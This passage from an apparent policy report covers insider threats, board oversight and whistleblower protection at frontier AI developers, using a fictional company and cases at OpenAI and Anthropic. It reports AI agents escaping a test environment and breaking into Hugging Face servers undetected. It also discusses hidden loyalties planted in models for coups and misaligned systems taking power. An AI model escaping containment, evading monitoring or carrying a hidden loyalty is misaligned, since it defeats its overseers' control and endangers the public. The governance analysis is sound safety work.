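One good reason to doubt the argument is that it depends on several things happening together. The most questionable is probably that one group gets far enough ahead, since rival companies and governments with models nearly as good could look for the plot and resist it. Governments would also have to put AI in charge of weapons and other essential systems before a hidden loyalty in a model could control them. Another reason is that Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the awareness, intelligence and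 independence to scheme on an attacker's behalf. But they thought models might gain these soon, so this objection weakens with each new generation.

One commenter in a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems, with few humans to keep those systems in check. Misaligned systems could then take power themselves. This risk might deter a careful leader, but a reckless one could go ahead, making both a coup and an AI takeover more likely.

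Larkfield can act without settling the argument. The controls that stop an engineer from single-handedly retraining a model can also apply to the chief executive, with little extra effort.

### What happened at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

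An independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns, so the crisis didn't directly test whether a board could block a dangerous model. But it does show the limits of a board's legal powers. The directors had the right to dismiss the chief executive, but they couldn't sustain the decision against opposition from the employees and investors the company needed. According to the review, the board had also acted without a full inquiry or notice to important stakeholders, which probably made it harder to win their support.

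Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, responded by citing the review's finding that safety concerns hadn't prompted the decision. Whoever is right, a board that learns about safety mainly from the chief executive will have trouble holding that person to account.

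Another possible protection is a guaranteed budget. When OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

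Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never came close to getting 20% and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests. The promise had no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could have given the team very little in the first year without clearly breaking the promise. The team did research and had no authority over releases, but when OpenAI lost the team, it also lost some of the people best able to question a release decision.

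OpenAI has since restructured, and its nonprofit foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, according to Stokel-Walker. Under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, but many of the other directors serve on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a professor of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

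### Anthropic's trust as it now stands

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial stake in the company who would choose a growing share of its directors. The trust would at first elect one of five directors and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

Anthropic became publicly traded on November 19, 2026. Its board now has seven seats, and the trust can fill four of them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, also describes a special share for the company's seven founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Outside investors therefore can't outvote the founders on these matters, which protects the company from commercial pressure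 but gives the founders more power.

A four-to-three board majority ends if one of the four leaves. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority of the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by October 7, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The vacancy alone ended the trust's majority, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would break a tie.

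The trust also has little direct say over models. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that under the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Unless the case for a release depended heavily on the "marginal risk" argument, trustees who objected would have to persuade or replace the directors, and the model might be on sale before they finished. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen anything in the prospectus that explicitly requires the board to decide on a dangerous release.

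Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, also reported that Anthropic was using an exemption from stock-exchange rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the board committee that handles nominations and governance. The board's safety and risk committee is more independent of executives. According to loops, its members in October were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both of whom the trust had chosen.

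The trust improves on a board that shareholders or founders elect entirely, but it probably would not have changed the outcome of a crisis like OpenAI's. Four determined directors could fire a chief executive but couldn't make the staff stay. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would hold after a missed revenue target. As a public company, Anthropic will now face pressure over revenue every quarter.

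### Which remedies work best

A reporting line to the board is worth having only if executives can't filter the reports. OpenAI's directors could demand information in 2023, but a board can't ask about a problem that nobody has mentioned. Larkfield's logging team could send raw test results to the board's safety committee and the chief executive at the same time. The committee should also meet regularly with the head of safety without other executives present.

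A protected budget needs an amount, a schedule and someone to check that the team receives it. Larkfield might guarantee its safety team 5% of the company's computing time each quarter, with internal auditors checking the usage logs. The team would know within three months if the company had broken its promise. Protecting people's jobs is harder, as Boeing's experience with salaries and furloughs suggests. The board committee could set the pay of the head of safety and the most senior evaluators, so that their pay doesn't depend on executives they may have to oppose.

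Since 2013, European Union law has barred banks from removing the head of risk management without approval from the part of the board that supervises management. A similar rule at an AI developer would be easy to evade on its own, because executives could keep the head of safety but take away the staff. The rule should also cover dissolving the team, moving it under a new manager or cutting its resources by more than, say, a tenth. This broader rule might have slowed the breakup of OpenAI's Superalignment team, but it would not have stopped Sutskever and Leike from resigning.

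Requiring written reasons for every override takes almost no effort. It won't stop a determined chief executive, but it makes it harder to claim later that nobody objected. Its main weakness is that it covers only open disagreements. If the head of safety gives in after a phone call, there is no override to write down, so a year without overrides could mean that everyone agreed or that the team had stopped objecting. The verdicts that Larkfield's approvers record before any discussion can help distinguish the two if someone counts how many change after a conversation with an executive.

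An outside veto is the strongest remedy on paper, but its effect depends on whether releases go ahead by default. Once OpenAI's chief executive has approved a release, it goes ahead unless the safety committee steps in. A committee that is busy, unsure or poorly informed will let the model through. If the release needed the committee's approval, the same committee would delay it instead. Larkfield should require such approval only for the few releases that could do severe harm.

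If Larkfield can adopt only two of these measures at first, it should probably send raw results to the board and require outside consent before anyone removes the head of safety or breaks up the team. The other remedies depend on someone independent knowing the test results and still being employed when the board asks about them.

### When nobody can check the safety team

Protecting a safety team from executives also makes it harder to correct the team when it is wrong. A head of safety whom nobody can dismiss could block a safe model out of stubbornness, favor a friend's research or use the team's access to unreleased models for private purposes. There is also a risk of a power seizure if the safety team controls the AI systems that monitor everyone else, because its leader is well placed to plant a secret loyalty in those systems.

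Outside bodies can have the same problem. Anthropic has explained that its existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Frazier called relying on five such people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The trust agreement wasn't public in early October, according to loops, so outsiders couldn't see what rules governed the trustees. No arrangement can fully protect a company against both its founders and its trustees. Mowshowitz believes founders and employees have the power to overrule the trust, which would help protect against the trustees but weaken protection against the founders.

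Larkfield can reduce the danger by giving its safety team the power to delay or refuse a release, but not the power to act on its own to launch a model, direct research or change another team's code. The safety team should give written reasons for a refusal, and the product team should be able to appeal to the board's safety committee. The head of safety could serve a single five-year term, so they would have no reappointment to campaign for. The committee could still remove them for misconduct or incompetence, with the consent of an outside member, but not for reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

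The safety team's access should go through the same approvals and logs as everyone else's. When outside reviewers repeat its evaluations, they should sample the models it blocked as well as those it cleared. Larkfield shouldn't tell them which is which until they have recorded their results.

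## Handling suspicion without silencing dissent

An inquiry can correct a safety team that has gone wrong, but executives can also use one to get rid of a critic. Accusing a head of safety of mishandling documents may remove her from a release decision faster than cutting her budget would. A developer should therefore write its procedure for inquiries before it has a suspect, when nobody knows whether the rules will help or hurt them.

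### What to do when someone comes under suspicion

Suppose an auditor at Larkfield repeats a cyber evaluation and the model scores 31%, after scoring 12% in the first test. The engineer who ran the first test may have deliberately loaded a weaker copy of the model or picked the wrong file by accident.

Larkfield should preserve the evidence before anyone questions the engineer. Two members of the logging team copy the raw answers, the scripts and their edit histories, the permission lists and the access logs, and turn off automatic deletion. They give a hash of the copy to an outside lawyer so that nobody can change the copy without detection. The copy should include material that might clear the engineer, such as a message asking a colleague which file to use. If the suspect belongs to the logging team, another department has to make the copy.

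Larkfield must then choose between suspending the engineer's access and monitoring how they use it. Monitoring may reveal accomplices, but a saboteur who can still run tests could do more harm. Immediate suspension on full pay is usually safer for anyone who can affect a safety decision, and Larkfield should tell colleagues that suspension does not imply guilt.

The inquiry should go to people outside the suspect's reporting line, and someone else has to take over the suspect's authority. The table shows a possible arrangement.

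| Suspect | Who investigates | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation engineer | Internal auditors | An engineer who did not work on the disputed tests |
| Head of safety | A law firm that the board's safety committee hires | A deputy whom the committee named in advance |
| Chief executive | Independent directors with their own lawyers | An executive whom the board named in advance |
| Automated reviewer | Engineers who neither built nor administer it | Human reviewers |

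An investigator shouldn't be someone the suspect recently criticized, even if the two work in different departments. If an automated reviewer is under suspicion, investigators should save its weights, instructions, thresholds and logs as evidence before anyone tries to fix it.

The deputy needs a working login and signing key, which Larkfield should test every few months. Naming the deputy in advance also makes a false accusation less useful, because an executive who wants the head of safety gone can't choose a more agreeable replacement. The deputy could be allowed to refuse a pending release alone but need an outside board member's consent to approve it.

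Next, the investigators list every decision the suspect touched. If the logs connect the engineer to 60 evaluations in 18 months, nine of which supported the release of models still in use, Larkfield should repeat those nine first. It could then repeat a random 15 of the other 51. If the engineer had falsified five of the 51, and each repeat exposed a falsification 80% of the time, Larkfield would have about a 75% chance of catching at least one. The list should also cover less obvious acts, such as edits to shared scripts, because a single edit could have changed the scores of tests that the engineer never ran.

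Until the repeats are finished, Larkfield can tighten the safeguards on the affected models or limit who uses them. If a new result agrees with the old one, a different person re-signs the approval. If it doesn't, Larkfield withdraws the approval and decides whether to restrict the model or take it out of use. This should happen even if the engineer made an honest mistake, since the model is just as dangerous.

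An innocent suspect should get their job and access back, along with a written statement that the inquiry cleared them. Everyone who knew of the suspicion should also receive the statement. Otherwise, colleagues may conclude that being associated with a strange result can end a career, and stop reporting strange results.

### How Robert Hanssen helped look for spies

Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who searched the bureau's files for his own name, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. In August 2003, a review by the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that he had escaped detection mostly because of the FBI's weak internal security rather than his skill as a spy.

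In the late 1980s, Hanssen worked in the FBI's Soviet analytical unit. The bureau had lost some of its most valuable Soviet sources, and his work included a study of what defectors and other sources had told it over the years about Soviet spies inside American agencies. The study could have contained clues to his own identity, and he was in a position to judge which clues looked credible. He also gave the study to the KGB.

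Hanssen took risks that ordinary checks might have caught. He put some of the KGB's money into a savings account in his own name, near FBI headquarters. In 25 years, the FBI never gave him a polygraph test, and it did little to review his finances. When he broke into a colleague's computer, his superiors accepted his explanation that he was demonstrating poor security. From 1995 he worked as a liaison at the State Department with almost no supervision. The FBI's case database recorded his searches for his own name, but nobody routinely checked those records.

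Meanwhile, investigators were pursuing an innocent man. The arrest of the CIA officer Aldrich Ames in 1994 had explained many, but not all, of the lost sources and secrets. The FBI assumed the remaining spy was also at the CIA and settled on an officer there, whom the press later identified as Brian Kelley. He had worked on a case that somebody betrayed, and investigators read ambiguous evidence as further proof. According to the review, senior FBI managers had doubts about the case against him but deferred to the investigators. The CIA kept Kelley on leave for about 18 months. The FBI finally identified Hanssen after buying material from a Russian source that included a recording of his voice.

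Hanssen's study shows why a safety function shouldn't investigate itself, but outside investigators can fail too, as Kelley's treatment shows. The FBI was outside the CIA, but it didn't seriously look for the spy in its own ranks. At Larkfield, a head of safety who investigated a false score would probably look for a dishonest engineer and not consider herself a suspect. The investigators should be independent of everyone who could have done it, and one of them should be assigned to argue that the main suspect is innocent.

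### The recording device at OpenAI

The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes a more recent case of suspected spying. On about September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. OpenAI determined that it had been there since about September 28.

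On October 9, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, an offense that carries a sentence of up to five years. They allege that security cameras recorded him on several dates near the room, which he had no authority to enter.

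Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) describes two further allegations about events on October 5, after OpenAI had found the first device. Alfozan allegedly entered the room and appeared to look behind the television, and OpenAI's security staff allegedly found a similar recorder in a bag containing his wallet. If the allegations are true, acting quietly at first gave investigators evidence they might not have obtained after an immediate announcement.

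The arrested OpenAI engineer's lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). The defense also says the engineer bought one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia more than two weeks before the device was allegedly installed, because the family planned to spend his paternity leave there. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit him to a new AI venture, but they haven't said what he might have wanted to do with the recordings. On October 19 a judge refused to release him to home confinement (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly to Saudi*). That ruling concerned his detention before trial and didn't decide who had placed the device.

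Nobody has publicly alleged that the recorder changed a safety decision. But executives might discuss an inquiry in such a room, and a suspect who heard them could destroy evidence, so investigators should assume that a well-placed insider may be listening.

The case also made older complaints more important. Five people told reporters that OpenAI employees had been warning leaders about weak security since before late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Some employees came to think that managers cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, including against insiders, and that its recent actions show the program is working. If the employees' account is right, a company that discourages internal criticism could make itself easier to spy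 on.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. No public account links them to the recording device. The dispute is about what they shared with people outside the company and whether they had permission.

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI about new reporting that the company may have limited the independent audit.

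OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules. A spokesperson accused them of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). On October 9 the company added that the firings followed a thorough investigation and "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as the Associated Press reported. It also said it couldn't do its work without a high degree of trust. A company like OpenAI has good reason to enforce its rules on secrecy, and a sincere concern about safety doesn't entitle an employee to decide alone which secrets to share.

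The researchers argue that they were doing their jobs. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they published on October 8, deny leaking information to the press about new, harder-to-monitor model designs. They describe three different situations:

- Korbak worked closely with outside investigators while OpenAI was still writing its policies for such work, and tried to follow the rules as they then stood. He said separately that he was told the reason for his firing was how he had communicated with METR.
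- Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning monitorable. He says that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, kept his managers informed and believed that senior leaders supported the work.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

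Balesni later wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter also mentions a rumor about a shared board-level memo. The researchers say OpenAI never raised this with them, so they had no chance to respond.

OpenAI's security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, according to a later Wall Street Journal report summarized in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said its use wasn't the only reason for the firings. This detail could support either side, because disappearing messages destroy evidence that an investigator might need,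 but people also routinely use them to protect sensitive conversations from hackers.

Several important facts are disputed or unknown. OpenAI hasn't publicly described the information or explained which rule each person broke, so outsiders can't tell whether the rules were clear at the time, whether managers had approved the contacts, or whether the company would have treated a less outspoken employee the same way. The researchers have an interest in defending themselves in their account, as OpenAI does in defending its decision.

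It is also unclear how the firings will affect outside checks. The researchers fear that OpenAI will use them as a reason to restrict METR, even though Sam Altman publicly committed on September 12 to giving independent evaluators access like that of employees. OpenAI denies abandoning its safety commitments, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and by late October it said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors. Between July 21 and August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had already tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found vulnerabilities in a past version. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting the system in use, but METR hadn't checked this.

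OpenAI could settle some of these questions without publishing its secrets. Its board committee could ask an outside lawyer to review the evidence, hear the researchers' replies and publish a short finding on whether the company had clear rules and applied them evenly.

### Telling dissent from sabotage

Investigators can judge a suspicious act by whether the person acted openly, whom they told, how much they disclosed, and whether they altered any safety work. The table applies these tests to five invented cases at Larkfield.

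| Act | Open? | Route | Amount disclosed | Safety work altered? | Likely judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer tells the board that a cyber test was too weak | Yes | Board safety committee | The test plan and score | No | Dissent |
| An engineer anonymously reports a hidden test result | Only the name is secret | State attorney general | The hidden result | No | Whistleblowing |
| A researcher sends raw answers to an approved evaluator from a private account | No | Approved recipient, unapproved channel | More than the evaluator needed | No | Possible breach of the rules |
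| A researcher sends a model's weights to a foreign company | No | None that could correct a problem | Far more than any warning needs | No | Theft |
| An engineer raises a score to stop a release they consider unsafe | No | None | Nothing | Yes | Sabotage |

Tampering with safety work is the strongest sign of sabotage. An engineer who falsifies a test score because they think the pass mark is too lenient may have better motives than the company's executives, but nobody can trust the test afterwards. The engineer could instead object, refuse to sign off or resign.

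Openness is harder to judge because whistleblowers often have good reason to hide their names. Tips catch more fraud than any other method, and some people would never send one if they had to sign it. Hiding the act itself, for example by deleting logs or lying about what was sent, is more suspicious than hiding a name. Proportion can also be misleading, since an honest employee may copy too many files for fear of losing access to them. The excess matters less if they gave the files only to a lawyer or regulator.

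On the public evidence, none of the three OpenAI researchers altered safety work, and the company hasn't publicly accused them of doing so. Whether the route was appropriate depends on whether Korbak's contacts with METR and Balesni's with other companies were permitted, which is the main point in dispute. The disappearing messages count somewhat against openness, while Wang's prompt report, if it happened as she describes, counts in her favor. Outsiders can't judge proportion without knowing what the three disclosed. The researchers may have broken rules, but these facts don't resemble the sabotage described in the fraud and insider-threat studies.

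A company should also examine its own conduct. If 40 Larkfield employees used an unapproved messaging app and the company fired only the three who had opposed a release, the rule against the app would look like a pretext. Before dismissing anyone in the safety function, Larkfield should check how it treated others who did the same thing, and let the employee answer every allegation it plans to rely on. Someone outside management should confirm that it did both.

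### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Even a fair internal procedure won't help an employee whose company refuses to follow it. The law offers employees some protection, which varies with where they work, what job they do and whom they tell.

| Law | Who it protects | Reports it protects | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | To the attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues able to investigate | Contractors, most other employees, and reports to the press |
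| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | Workers, contractors, job applicants, former staff and others | Internally, to authorities and, in some circumstances, to the public | Dangers that break no covered EU law; uncertain reach over staff elsewhere |
| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of publicly traded companies and their contractors | Suspected securities violations and certain kinds of fraud | Safety problems that don't involve fraud or mislead investors |

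California's law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing covered employees for reporting that they reasonably believe the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. A catastrophic risk is broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

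An evaluation engineer at Larkfield would probably qualify for this protection, but the infrastructure engineer who runs the automated reviewer might not. An older California law protects employees in general when they report suspected lawbreaking, but badly weakening a safety test may not be illegal. Neither law clearly protects an employee who shares information with a private evaluator such as METR. This gap will matter more as developers rely on outsiders to check their work.

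The EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. Companies with at least 50 workers generally need an internal reporting channel, but employees can also go straight to the authorities. Employees can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. When a whistleblower suffers retaliation, the employer has to justify its action. The directive works through national laws, so the details vary by country.

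US federal protection for AI whistleblowers comes mostly from laws written for other purposes. Sarbanes-Oxley, for example, could help someone at a publicly traded developer who reports that the company lied to investors about a safety test. The Dodd-Frank Act adds rewards and stronger remedies for people who report securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but it doesn't protect employees from retaliation if they complain only to their managers. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report suspected lawbreaking, but not for telling a journalist or an outside evaluator. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect employees who report AI security vulnerabilities and dangers to the public, even when no existing law forbids them.

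Legal protection is also slow. An employee might win a retaliation case two years after the company fired them, when the model they objected to could already have a successor. A developer can close some of the gaps sooner by contract. Larkfield could extend California's protections to all its staff and contractors, name the outside evaluators they may speak to, and specify which information and channels they can use. Those rules would protect employees who follow them and make violators easier to identify.

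## Judging whether a developer's protections are adequate

A developer's rules on approvals, logs, repeat tests and protection for employees who speak up are useful only if it follows them. A director, regulator or outside evaluator assessing whether the developer protects its safety function therefore has to look beyond the written policy.

Policy and practice can differ for a long time. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that those classifiers didn't run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms until April 2026. The roughly 50,000 people with access generated around 133 million exchanges. An assessor who read only a description of the classifiers could easily have missed this gap. Sending a test prompt through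 each route to the model would probably have exposed it in an afternoon.

### What an assessor should ask for

| Evidence | How to check it | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Authority table | Pick several rows and compare them with permissions exported directly from the systems | One party can act and hide it, or holds a power that the table leaves out |
| Overrides | Start from the logs of releases and loosened safeguards, and ask for the approval behind each | A change has neither an approval nor a recorded override |
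| Refused approvals | Read the refusals and find out what happened next | A refused request later went through with no new evidence |
| Unannounced exercises | Compare the results with the sealed list of planted cases | There were none in the past year, or nobody fixed and retested a control that missed a case |
| Logs | Watch an administrator try to change them | An entry changes or disappears, and nobody outside the administrator's team notices |

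An assessor should start with the logs rather than the company's own list of overrides, because the most worrying overrides won't be on that list. If the logs show that someone loosened a classifier on March 3, the assessor should ask who agreed to the change.

A lack of refusals is suspicious only if there were many requests. Suppose careful reviewers would refuse 2% of requests. The chance of no refusals among 400 code changes is about 0.03%, so the reviewers are probably approving changes without reading them. Among 20 model releases the chance is 67%, so a record without refusals is very weak evidence about whether the reviewers are careful.

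To test the logs, the assessor can have the logging team write two dummy entries. An administrator with the highest level of access tries to edit the first and delete the second, then tries to change a harmless setting without the system recording it. The last attempt matters because chained hashes can reveal an altered entry, but not one that the system never wrote. The test should use the live log, since a copy may have different permissions.

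An assessor should also interview the people who approve releases. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes checking whether decision-makers can explain the safety argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. Its researchers devised tests for this but hadn't yet tried them on anyone. A simple version is to ask a release approver what could make the reported score wrong. If they can't answer, their approval is probably a formality.

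These results shouldn't be averaged, because excellent logs and a long list of exercises don't make up for an engineer who can approve a model alone and hide the approval.

Outside reviewers have often had too little access to collect this evidence. For their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it redacted nothing, and the reviewers expect different terms in future. Reviews of documents can still be critical. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. But someone who sees only a report can't tell whether an insider changed a number before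 it was included.

Anthropic also promises a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The review does not cover "substantive outcomes", so the company could pass by holding every required meeting even if the test results were false.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues suggest organizing the evidence around whether an insider has the means to cause serious harm, a motive to do it, and an opportunity to do it undetected. They ask developers to report different indicators for each.

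The main evidence about means is how much more an internal model would help someone build a weapon or attack a network than a public model would. Developers can measure this with controlled experiments and tests of dangerous abilities. They can also check whether the model refuses harmful requests from authorized staff.

The indicators of motive include background checks for high-risk jobs, violations of security rules (even innocent ones), and the number of people the company has flagged as possible risks. A low number of flagged people could mean either that the staff are trustworthy or that nobody is looking. Delaney and colleagues concede that even excellent vetting may miss foreign agents.

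To show how much opportunity insiders have, a developer would report how many employees and contractors have each level of access, including access to models with reduced safety filters. It would also describe its logging, its rules for when more than one person must approve an action, and its penetration tests, in which authorized testers try to break through the defenses. Some of those tests should simulate an insider with help from a foreign intelligence service.

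Arguments based on means weaken as models improve. Arguments based on opportunity are strongest when the developer regularly tests its controls, because controls can fail in unexpected ways.

This framework covers only part of the problem of false clearances, because Delaney and colleagues exclude harm that insiders could do without using their access to internal models. An engineer who changes a test score in a database needs no help from a model. Even if Larkfield showed that its models give insiders no new ability to make weapons, a regulator would still know nothing about who can alter the score. Most of the useful evidence about false clearances concerns who has the opportunity to cause one.

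Delaney and colleagues would put the insider evidence in their confidential annex for regulators, so that saboteurs can't use it. For the same reason, companies rarely publish penetration tests. But the public then has to rely on the regulator, which may not have enough experts to judge what it receives. Larkfield could partly address this by publishing how many exercises it ran and how many succeeded, without describing the methods.

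### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require large developers to describe their protections in a plan and then follow it. Delaney and colleagues note that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. Larkfield could lawfully publish and follow a plan in which its head of safety alone approves every release, but it would break the law if it promised two approvers and used one. This gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to promise as little as possible.

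| Rule | Internal use | Insiders | Minimum standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks; report on them every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or theft, including by staff | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Substantially the same | Substantially the same | No |
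| EU Code of Practice | Tell the EU's AI Office how the company uses a model, including to build or test other models | Protect against insider threats, including sabotage by models | Partly, for companies that sign |
| White House accord | Monitor models during training and deployment | General checks by an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No; voluntary |

New York amended its act in early 2026 to follow California's closely, and the amended act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Both states' rules cover a developer's decision to use a model extensively inside the company, even if it never releases the model.

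California also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, so an executive who knowingly published a false test result could put the company in breach. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could soon die or be badly hurt. The definition of a critical safety incident covers events such as someone being injured or killed because a model's weights were tampered with, so a false score that Larkfield caught in time would probably not count.

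The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to a minimum standard because signatories agree to protect against insiders, not just to describe their approach. The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Delaney and colleagues consider it less clear that the act itself covers internal use.

President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three. A company that built all four properly would have much of what an assessor should look for. But the accord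 creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it only "morally binding".

Trump also signed an executive order that day, but it only told the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had not publicly released its separate framework for AI models by October 13.

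### What developers admit about insiders

Developers often describe their security using the five-level scale in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). Each level describes the attackers a company could probably stop from stealing a model's weights. Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop most ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies, and SL5 should stop those agencies' highest-priority operations. RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible", according to Blockchain News.

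RAND's SL3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 belong to different scales, though they are easy to confuse. In 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers, and its February 2026 risk report kept that exclusion. Delaney and colleagues quote the company's explanation that "defending against such actors requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved."

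In its July policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends that the whole industry reach roughly SL4 and ensure that even malicious insiders with the most access gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. In its August risk report, Anthropic argues that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment (bad goals that somebody trains into a model on purpose) is low.

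The same report describes Model 2, a model that Anthropic had no plans to offer outside the company. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the report expresses less confidence in its assessment than before, partly because its most concrete tests no longer capture improvements in ability. When tests are less informative, decisions depend more on judgments that an insider could skew.

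OpenAI and Google DeepMind have been less specific. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI says that safeguards should withstand malicious actors inside and outside the company. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework describes protections for internal uses where a model might undermine human control, which is a different threat from a dishonest employee. Neither statement specifies which insiders the company could stop.

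OpenAI has acknowledged a related weakness. Gioino reports that the company deliberately left safeguards off for the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and that its monitoring missed what the agents were doing. A human insider in the same environment might also have gone unnoticed.

RAND's scale is useful for judging protection against theft, but a company could reach a high level on it and still leave one engineer able to falsify a safety test. An assessor needs a separate measure for false clearances, and the collusion threshold is a good one.

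### Larkfield before and after its changes

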